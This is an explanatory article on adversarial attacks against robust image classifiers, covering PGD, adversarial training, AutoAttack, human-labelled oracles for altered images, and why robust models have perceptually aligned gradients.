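# Attacks on robust image classifiers that change the image's true label

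## Image attacks and the rule that they must not change the label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack searches for a change to the picture that makes the label wrong. Interest in such attacks grew rapidly in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint for people to notice could make the best neural networks of the time mislabel images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the literature at more than 3,000 papers.

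A robustness test needs a correct label for the altered image, and testers usually reuse the original's. If the photograph showed a cat before the attack, "cat" is still the correct answer afterwards. This assumption is safe when nobody can see the change, but a larger change can produce a picture that people would also call a dog. The test then marks a classifier wrong for giving the same answer as people. The meaning of a published robustness score therefore depends on how often this happens and whether such an answer should count as an error.

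### What an attack changes, and by how much

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs on which much of this research runs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. It has ten classes, among them cat, dog, horse, ship and truck. A neural network turns the 3,072 numbers of an image $x$ into ten scores $g_1(x), \dots, g_{10}(x)$, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score:

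$$f(x) = \arg\max_k \, g_k(x)$$

A standard conversion turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$, then the usual measure of how wrong it is, the cross-entropy loss, is $L = -\log p_y$. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows as $p_y$ falls. Ordinary training adjusts the network's internal weights so that the loss goes down. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so that the loss goes up:

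$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest change allowed. An attack of this form is untargeted, because any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a cat. Most tests give the attacker full knowledge of the network, including its weights.

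The subscript $p$ indicates how to measure the size of the change. Under L-infinity, the size is the largest change to any single number in the list. Under L2, it is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce and colleagues run the public RobustBench leaderboard, which fixes the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Computers store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100, for example, can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

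An attacker may change all 3,072 values by the full eight steps at once. The L2 size of that change is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Under the L2 limit, an attacker could shift a single value by half its range, or shift every value by a little over two steps. The two limits permit different kinds of change, and a model that withstands one kind may not withstand the other.

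### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard way to run the search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the step for an L-infinity budget, which in the notation above is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left( \nabla_x L(x^{t}, y) \right) \right)$$

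For each number in the image, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, up or down. The attack then moves every number by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Finally, the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any number that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to a distance of $\varepsilon$.

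Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their training images with ten such steps, each of size 2/255, under a budget of 8/255. Take a colour value of 100 that the gradient pushes upward every time. It goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. (In practice the search starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from the original image.)

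In the formula, $y$ is the label of the original image, and it stays the same at every step. Nothing in the formula depends on what the altered image looks like to a person. Faint static can raise the loss, and so can a change that makes the cat look more like a dog. The search takes whichever direction raises the loss fastest.

### Adversarial training and how researchers score it

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the trainer first runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights so that the network gives the original labels to the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum, with $\theta$ for the weights:

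$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attack and the outer part is the training. This produces a robust model, meaning one whose answers resist small changes. The model learns to output $y$ for every change within the budget, so both training and testing rely on the assumption that $y$ is still the correct label.

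The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the model still gives the original label after the attack. Strictly, an image should count only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the budget, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general. An attack can miss changes that would cause an error, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

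Weak attacks were a serious problem in the early literature. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace part of it to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant does not change its answers, but it moves the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so a fragile model looks robust. They proposed AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original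 paper had reported for all but two, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 of them.

AutoAttack at 8/255 became the common benchmark for robustness on CIFAR-10, and it still is. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses it to report results. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard, in *VanillaBench* (2026), reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. Even this model therefore misclassifies about 25 in every 100 test images under AutoAttack, about 18 of them because of the attack.

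Whether all of those are failures depends on how one counts. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the standard metric as an error rate, which is one minus the robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust error} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta^{*}) \neq y \,\big]$$

Here $\delta^{*}$ is the change that the attack found. For an image $x$ and label $y$ drawn at random from the data, the formula gives the probability that the model's answer on the altered image, $f(x+\delta^{*})$, differs from the original image's label, $y$. The formula has no term for what the altered image now shows.

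*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an altered image as adversarial only if its true label, as judged by people, is the same as the original's and the model gives a different label. The error formula omits the requirement that the true label stay the same. The formula and the definition agree if the true label is the same everywhere within the budget. Otherwise, the formula counts errors that the definition excludes.

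### The job of the small budget

Researchers knew they were relying on this assumption. Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and suggested better notions of similarity as future work. Croce and colleagues state the rule explicitly. The budgets on their leaderboard come from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary image within the budget. The benchmark depends on this being true, because running it involves no human check of the attacked images. If a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every colour value shifts by at most 3%, nobody needs to look at it, and a computer can score thousands of images against existing labels. This saves a lot of work, which probably explains much of the appeal of small pixel budgets.

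Pixel distance, however, is a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice but which is a large change under any Lp measure for most images. Two altered images can also be at the same L2 distance from an original while one looks almost untouched and the other plainly damaged. Raising $\varepsilon$ to allow more harmless changes therefore allows more harmful ones too.

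Their larger complaint was that the rules fitted no real attacker. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same set-up, in which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it by a small Lp distance. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need an altered image that people cannot distinguish from the original, but found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or add a border, and viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

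In the boxing case, the attacker can change the pixels as much as they like, provided viewers can still watch the match, so the rule against changing the label follows from what the attacker wants. Not every attacker's goal leads to this rule. Gilmer and colleagues also discuss an intruder who must pass for a particular person at a checkpoint with a face-recognition camera and a guard. This attacker would prefer a disguise that also fools the guard, which would change the human's answer as well as the machine's.

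### Attacks outside pixel distance

Unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on pixel distance, grew out of this dissatisfaction. Some recolour the parts of a scene that look natural in many colours, such as a wall, and leave skin and sky alone. Others warp the image, moving its pixels along a smooth field of small displacements. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, simulated weather. They tuned the parameters of a program that draws random fog until the fog misled the classifier, and did the same with the brightness and direction of falling snow. They wanted such attacks because developers were testing their defences on the same Lp attacks that they had trained on, which makes a defence look stronger than it is, while real adversaries change their methods, as online advertisers do to get past ad blockers. Song and colleagues created images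 from scratch by training a generative model, a network that draws new pictures of a requested class, and searching its inputs for a picture that the classifier got wrong. Their motivating example was a stop sign manufactured with a different font or size to fool a classifier, which drivers would still read as a stop sign. More recent attacks use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to edit a compressed representation of a photograph and decode the result.

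The name "unrestricted adversarial examples" dates from 2018, when two groups used it at about the same time. One of them, Brown, Carlini and colleagues, proposed a contest with prize money in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). Defenders would submit a model that classifies a picture as "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers, with full access to the model, could send in any picture and would win if the model confidently gave the wrong label. A defence that remained unbroken for 90 days would win the main prize. To keep defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a set of ordinary images.

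The organisers had no labelled starting image nearby to take the correct label from, so they needed people to supply it. An attack would count only if all the human judges agreed that the picture was unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle, and the model had chosen the other. Because this judging takes time and money, the organisers capped each team at ten attacks a day. Song and colleagues also relied on people, paying five crowd workers to label each generated picture and taking the majority vote.

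The rule still applied when researchers moved beyond pixel-level attacks. Kang and colleagues require that an attack leave the true label unchanged "according to an oracle or human". Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, make it the first condition of their formal definition, which requires that the label people most often give to the altered image be the one they most often give to the original. But researchers no longer had an easy way to enforce the rule. The strength of a fog attack is a setting in a fog-drawing program, and its value does not by itself show that a dog behind the fog is still recognisable. Kang and colleagues used two criteria to set the maximum strength of their attacks, one of which was the point at which the images began to confuse people.

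Large pixel budgets also let an attack change the true label. With an L-infinity budget of half the colour range, an attacker can move every value of every image to the midpoint and turn the whole test set into identical grey squares, for which no original label is correct. The budget needed to change the label differs from image to image, and for some images it may be below the standard 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small study with human labellers that, after AutoAttack at 8/255 against their best model, the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

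## What counts as the true label of an altered image

To say that an attack has changed an image's true label, one needs a source of true labels that covers altered images. A dataset has labels only for the originals. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a source an oracle. They define it as a function that takes any image and returns either one of the classes or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "no label":

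$$\mathcal{O}: \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1, \dots, C\} \cup \{\bot\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10) and $C$ is the number of classes. The oracle needs the extra output because many images show none of the $C$ classes. A uniform grey square shows none of them, and most images made of 3,072 random values look like static. An ordinary classifier has no such output, so it assigns one of its ten classes even to the grey square.

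Given an oracle, the model is wrong on an altered image $x'$ if $\mathcal{O}(x')$ is a class and the model's answer $f(x')$ is a different one. But nobody has the oracle as a computer program. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls this kind of error "typically not measurable", because altered images come without labels, and uses the original label instead.

### Old prediction, old label or new label

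*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare the model's answer on the altered image with. Some papers use the model's answer on the original, some use the original's true label, and some use the altered image's true label. All three give the same result if the model was right on the original and no change within the budget affects the true label. If a change within the budget can affect the true label, the results can differ greatly. For example, a classifier that always agrees with the oracle has zero error under attack, whatever the budget, when its answers are compared with the altered image's true label. Its error can be large under the other two definitions, because they count it as wrong when an attack turns a cat into a dog and it correctly answers "dog".

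The substitution can also make a bad classifier look good. Diochnos and colleagues show this with a toy problem whose inputs are rows of switches, each on or off at random. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when switches 1 and 2 are both on, but a program has learned a rule that is too strict, answering "yes" only when switches 1 to 20 are all on. In a random row, about ten of those twenty are off, so an attacker has to flip about ten switches to change the rule's answer, and the rule looks very robust when judged by its old predictions. But the attacker can make the rule wrong just by turning on switches 1 and 2, because the correct answer is then "yes" and the rule still answers "no". This takes about one flip on average, and none for the quarter of rows in which both switches are already on.

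Diochnos and colleagues conclude that error should be defined by the altered input's true label, and that the other comparisons can at best estimate this error. For images, this requires asking people what the altered image shows.

### From many people's answers to one label

People disagree, so a study needs a rule for turning their answers into the oracle's single output. Suppose twenty people look at an attacked photograph of a cat. Eleven call it a dog, six call it a cat, and three cannot tell. Under a plurality vote, the label is "dog", and the attack has changed it. Under a rule that requires 70% agreement, the image is unlabelable, because only 55% chose "dog". A researcher can also keep the full distribution of 55% "dog", 30% "cat" and 15% "cannot tell" without choosing a single label.

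All of these rules are in use. Fazlija and colleagues take the most common answer. Tramèr and colleagues used both a threshold and a plurality vote in a study of altered handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They asked 40 people to label the images and counted the label as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. The threshold made no difference for unaltered digits, because all the labellers agreed on 98 out of 100 and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. For 100 digits altered by an attack that changes few pixels, they report 55 with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. To score classifiers, they used a plurality vote instead, which also assigns a class to the images without agreement.

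Song and colleagues gave their five labellers an "N/A" button for pictures that looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time. All five labellers agreed on only about half of the generated images, depending on the dataset, so a unanimity rule would have discarded the rest. Brown and colleagues proposed a strict unanimity rule for their bird-or-bicycle contest. Each of at least three labellers had to answer "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other, where "definitely" meant being confident that no other labeller would disagree.

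Raising the threshold above one half can change an image's label from a class to "no label", but not from one class to another. A classifier's answer on an image with no label never counts as an error, so a stricter threshold can lower the number of errors a study finds but cannot raise it. The share of images with no label is therefore worth reporting next to the error count.

Keeping the whole distribution of people's answers avoids the need for a threshold, but it requires many answers per image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 answers for the 10,000 unaltered test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. They argue that a single label is a fair summary only if people would give no other answer, which is not the case for some of these small, blurry images. Labellers had to choose one of ten classes and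 could not say that they couldn't tell, so an unrecognisable image would show up as answers scattered over several classes.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a few CIFAR-10 test images whose official label contradicts what people say, and concluded that they are mislabelled. If a study shows people only the attacked version of such an image, it will mistake the labelling error for a change caused by the attack. Studies can avoid this by having people label the original too, as Bartoldson and colleagues did.

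An image's true label can also depend on who is asked. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits that one neural network might classify as a 3 and another as a 7, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. They then trained networks to predict the answers. Training on the whole group's answers raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers raised accuracy on that person's choices by about 5 more points, and it helped for 241 of the 246 people. Most of what the networks could learn was therefore common to the group, but some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

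### How a benchmark and an oracle score the same answer

Once a study has chosen a rule, it can compare the standard score with the oracle's. The table shows this comparison for an attacked photograph of a cat.

| People's answer | Model's answer | Standard benchmark | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still "cat" | "cat" | Correct | Correct |
| Still "cat" | Any other class | Error | Error |
| Now "dog" | "cat" | Correct | Error |
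| Now "dog" | "dog" | Error | Correct |
| Now "dog" | A third class, such as "frog" | Error | Error |
| No label | "cat" | Correct | Not scored |
| No label | Any other class | Error | Not scored |

If people still see a cat, the two scores agree. If people now see a dog, one score counts "cat" as right and "dog" as wrong, and the other does the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example if the model still answers "cat". If people can't label the image, the benchmark still marks the model right or wrong, although there is no correct class. A model could reasonably abstain on such an image, as Brown and colleagues allowed in their contest, but the standard benchmark requires an answer.

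The table also gives a way to correct a published error count. Start with the counted errors. Subtract those on which the model gave the people's new label. Subtract the unlabelable images among the counted errors. What remains is wrong by either standard. Then add the relabelled images on which the model kept its original answer, since the benchmark passed these as correct. Write $y$ for the original label, $f$ for the model's answer on the altered image, $t = \mathcal{O}(x')$ for the oracle's answer, and $N(\cdot)$ for the number of images that satisfy a condition. Then

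$$N(f \neq t,\ t \neq \bot) \;=\; N(f \neq y) \;-\; N(f = t \neq y) \;-\; N(f \neq y,\ t = \bot) \;+\; N(f = y,\ t \notin \{y, \bot\})$$

Suppose a benchmark counts 250 errors on 1,000 attacked images. People agree with the model's new answer on 40 of these and can't label another 30. They also give a new label to 15 of the 750 images that the model passed. The number of true errors is therefore 250 − 40 − 30 + 15 = 195. The error rate depends on whether the denominator includes the images that people can't label. If there are 50 of these in all, the rate is 19.5% with them and 20.5% without.

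Scoring a network against human labels of the altered images, instead of the original labels, can raise or lower its error count. In one test by Tramèr and colleagues, a network with a mathematical proof of robustness kept the original label on 96 of 100 altered digits, so a benchmark would count 4 errors. It agreed with the human labels on only 63, so it made 37 true errors. If every digit had a human label, at least 33 of those errors were on images whose true label had changed while the network's answer stayed the same.

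To measure the added term, people have to look at images that the model gave their original label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people only the 2,629 attacked images that their model got wrong, and sorted the invalid ones into "Deceptive" and "Ambiguous". To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, they assumed that people would give the other 7,371 images their original labels. This design provides data for estimating both subtractions but not the addition.

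### Three conditions that can fail separately

The standard idea of an adversarial example combines several requirements, and the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example in *SCOOTER* separates them. Fazlija and colleagues start from an image $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the model gives. An unrestricted attack changes $x$ into $x'$. Let $h(x)$ be the label that people most often give to image $x$, and let $R_H(x)$ be people's rating of how real the image looks, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The altered image must then satisfy three conditions:

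1. People's most common label stays the same: $h(x') = h(x)$.
2. The model's answer differs from it: $f(x') \neq h(x')$.
3. People do not notice the edit: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \le \Delta$, with averages taken over many images and a tolerance $\Delta$ that Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. If an editing program seamlessly replaces a cat with a dog and the model still outputs "cat", the model is wrong and nobody notices the edit, but the true label has changed. If the program instead darkens the cat's fur slightly and the model still outputs "cat", the label is unchanged and nobody notices the edit, but the model is right, so the attack has failed. If an attack turns a green lizard bright red and the model misclassifies it, people still see a lizard, but the edit is obvious.

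Not everyone accepts the third condition. Song and colleagues describe a stop sign with an unusual font, which may look odd to every driver but is still dangerous if a car misreads it. Only the first two conditions matter for scoring errors. They are easy to confuse with the third, because evidence that people notice an edit can look like evidence that they see another class. People in the *SCOOTER* experiment noticed all six attacks, but they rated only whether images looked modified, so the result doesn't show whether any label changed.

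### Hard cases

The oracle returns one class or none, which does not suit a photograph that shows, for example, a cat and a dog side by side. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such images from the start, since an attacker could otherwise claim success by steering the model from one valid label to the other. Brown and colleagues exclude them too. But an attack can also create the problem by adding a second object to a picture that had only one, so that both the original label and the new one are true. If people must choose a single class, their votes may split and leave the image unlabelable, in the same category as grey static, even though its contents are clear. An oracle that returned a set of acceptable labels would handle this better, because the model would be right if its answer were in the set.

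The label people give an image also depends on how long they see it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people attacked photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cuts visual processing short. In the main test, each change had a size of 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label of the unaltered photograph, and kept the changes small enough that a person with unlimited time would still give that label. The experiment needed a standard like this because if the true label were whatever people answered, no image could ever fool them.

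There is good evidence that the true label should be the answer people give when they are not hurried, and that a labelling study that hurries its participants measures something else. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used computer models of objects rendered from odd angles, so the correct answer did not depend on anyone's opinion. With unlimited time, people chose the correct answer over one wrong alternative 98.9% of the time. They did clearly worse when they saw the same images for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. Even two seconds may be too short for a very hard image. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) tested image fragments that people can only just recognise, and found that recognition was better without a time limit than at two seconds.

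An image whose pixels are halfway between two classes often doesn't look halfway to people, so ⊥ may not be the right label for it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) blended pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, told people which two classes were in each blend, and asked them to estimate the proportions. The typical equal blend looked about equal, but people judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.63 for equal blends and 0.79 for blends of nine parts to one. In a small follow-up with eight people who could choose any class, some answers named classes that weren't in the blend.

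When a picture divides people equally between two classes, a plurality vote among 51 labellers can come out 26 to 25, so one person's answer decides whether the model made an error. The full distribution of answers is a better standard for such pictures. Peterson and colleagues score a model by the cross-entropy between people's answers and the model's probabilities, which is lowest when the two match. By this measure, a model that gives each class 50% does better than one that is certain of either.

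The last case is a photograph of a frog, altered until everyone who looks at it sees a deer. Its true label could be "deer", which is what the picture now shows, or "frog", which is what was in front of the camera. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and that it is "philosophically difficult" to say what the real object is in a picture that is not of a real object. They assume that the altered photograph keeps the label of the clean one.

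People who serve as the oracle and see only the altered image can judge only what that image shows. The standard benchmark instead uses the label of the object that was photographed. Diochnos and colleagues call this the "corrupted instance" view, in which the classifier receives a damaged copy and has to recover the label of the original. On that view, the model and all the people are wrong to answer "deer".

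For some images, only one of the questions has an answer. Song and colleagues generated pictures from scratch, without photographing any object, so the only label these pictures can have is the label of what they show. The contest rules of Brown and colleagues do not count a painting of a bird or a toy bird as a bird, which suggests that the real object matters, but they do count a photorealistic computer rendering, even though no real bird was photographed.

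## Why attacks on robust models draw features of another class

How an attacked image looks depends on the gradient that PGD follows. An ordinary network's gradient looks like static, and following it makes a picture grainy. For a robust model, the gradient often contains shapes that people recognise, and following it far enough can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that most raise a model's score for a class look like that class to people. The name dates from *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019).

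### Attacks on standard and robust models

The best-known demonstration comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet, then displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture, only rescaling and clipping it. The gradients of the standard networks looked like noise, while those of the robust networks followed features such as the edges of the object.

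Tsipras and colleagues also ran attacks with budgets much larger than the training budgets. They had trained their L2-robust CIFAR-10 network against changes of size 0.314, and they attacked it with changes of size 4.7. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, the smaller change shifts each value by about 1.4 steps out of 255 and the larger by about 22. On standard networks, the untargeted attack produced noisy versions of the original. On robust networks, it produced pictures that often looked like examples of another class. When they blended an original with its attacked version in varying proportions, they got a smooth and plausible transition between the two classes. They remark that budgets of this size can truly change an image's class, so nobody could train a network to resist them.

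Tsipras and colleagues judged the resemblance themselves by looking at sample pictures. Some earlier evidence came from human subjects. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that attacks on networks trained with a penalty on their gradients also fooled people.

Training with that penalty involves no attacks, which suggests that adversarial training is not the only way to get aligned gradients. Kaur and colleagues also found aligned gradients with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its scores over many copies of the image with random noise added. They attacked a smoothed ImageNet network with an L2 budget of 40, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. The attacked images took on coherent features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network but not with a standard one.

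### Drawing pictures with a classifier

If following the gradient adds features of a class, a robust classifier should be able to generate images of that class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They fitted a normal distribution to the photographs of a class and drew a random sample from it, which gives a blurry patch of roughly the right colours. They then ran 60 steps of targeted PGD towards the class. Their ImageNet network was trained only to classify, against attacks with an L2 budget of 3, and it classified just 45% of images correctly. With a budget of 40 for generating images, it still produced recognisable pictures across the 1,000 classes. The same method filled in blanked-out patches and turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into photograph-like images.

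On ImageNet, the pictures made by Santurkar and colleagues had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, the leading image generator of the time. This score rises when a separate classifier labels generated pictures confidently. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and should be low, was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues give a plausible reason for the conflict. Their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so a classifier's confidence in them is weak evidence that they look right. On CIFAR-10, their method scored worse than BigGAN even on the Inception Score.

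Researchers still use robust classifiers in this way. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains one to steer an image generator, and cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret as a reason not to use a standard classifier. They showed that a standard classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, so an accurate classifier may still have meaningless gradients.

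### An example with one visible and 10,000 faint features

Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference between standard and robust models with a small mathematical model. Suppose, for example, that a classifier must tell class +1 from class −1. Each image has one visible feature, which equals the class (+1 or −1) in 95% of images and has the wrong sign in the other 5%. It also has 10,000 faint features, each of which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of +0.02 in class +1 and −0.02 in class −1.

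One faint feature is almost useless alone, because its sign matches the class only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, which puts the mean of 0.02 two standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average is therefore right 97.7% of the time, more often than the visible feature. The most accurate classifier combines the visible and faint features and is right 99.2% of the time, relying mostly on the faint ones.

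An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.04 can subtract 0.04 from each faint feature in an image of class +1. The mean of these features then falls from +0.02 to −0.02, exactly what it would be in class −1. Such attacks reduce the accuracy of the averaging rule from 97.7% to 2.3%, and that of the combined classifier from 99.2% to about 10%, even though they hardly change the visible feature.

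Adversarial training against this attack makes the faint features worthless. If a linear classifier gives a faint feature the weight $w$, the feature adds $0.02w$ on average to the score for the correct class, and the attacker can take away $0.04|w|$. The result is

$$0.02\,w - 0.04\,|w| < 0 \quad \text{for every } w \neq 0$$

so the best weight is zero. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a common type of linear classifier. The trained classifier then uses only the visible feature, and it is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. To fool it on an image that it gets right, an attacker has to push the visible feature past zero. This takes a change of about 1, which is 25 times the training budget, and people can see it.

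The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. The standard classifier's gradient is therefore spread thinly over 10,000 features and looks like static, while the robust classifier's gradient contains only the visible feature.

The robust classifier is less accurate as a result, at 95% instead of 99.2%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable in their model. If the visible feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered images has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

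The mechanism also operates on real images, at least for simple classifiers. In an experiment with linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens, the standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. On the training images, the attack cut the standard classifier's accuracy from 98% to 14% and the robust one's from 94% to 76%. The mathematics shows that robust training removes features that are weak relative to the budget, but it doesn't cover human vision, so we have to assume that people see the features that remain.

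The example also depends on the L-infinity budget. Changing 10,000 features by 0.04 each has an L2 size of 4, which is larger than moving the visible feature by 1. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) covers the L2 case with a different model, in which each class has a normal distribution. In that model, adversarial training turns the gradient towards the line joining the two class means. An attacker who follows the gradient moves an image of one class towards the average image of the other.

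Visible features in photographs also take intermediate values, so an attack with an ordinary budget can reverse some of them. For example, a change of 0.04 is enough to reverse a feature whose value is 0.03 instead of 1. The attack then succeeds on a robust model without changing the image dramatically, and people may well have found the original ambiguous.

### Off-manifold robustness

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the leading explanation of why the features that survive training are ones that people see. Nearly all possible pictures are static, and Srinivas and colleagues assume that natural images lie on a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all pictures. From a photograph of a cat, some directions run along the surface, such as a slight turn of the head or a change in the colour of the fur. Moving in a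 direction that leads off the surface adds static.

The gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part that leaves it, at right angles to each other. The off-surface share is

$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

If the part along the surface has length 3 and the part off it has length 4, then $\rho = 16/25 = 0.64$. Shortening the off-surface part to 1 lowers $\rho$ to 0.1.

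Their first theorem connects $\rho$ to robustness. Adding a little random noise to the image, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, changes the model's output by roughly the gradient times the noise, and the average squared change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. If the noise is only in off-surface directions, the average squared change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$. The ratio of the two is $\rho$ again. A model therefore responds weakly to off-surface noise, relative to noise in general, exactly when its gradient lies along the surface. This holds for very small noise. Larger noise requires assumptions about how sharply the surface curves.

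A gradient that lies along the surface does not have to draw features of another class, because a change of background also leads from one natural image to another. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the pixels that carry none. They prove in their second theorem that the gradient of the ideal classifier, which outputs the true probability of every class, lies entirely in the signal. This division does not always exist. If a dataset mixes deep-space images with landscapes, the background also carries information about the class, so there is no distractor.

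The rest of the account consists of the hypotheses that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies in the signal, and that robust training produces such gradients. The second is surprising because the training penalises sensitivity equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the effect of losing sensitivity depends on the direction. The training images lie on a surface, and a model that stops responding to changes along it can no longer tell the classes apart. There are no training images off the surface, so a model can stop responding in those directions without losing accuracy.

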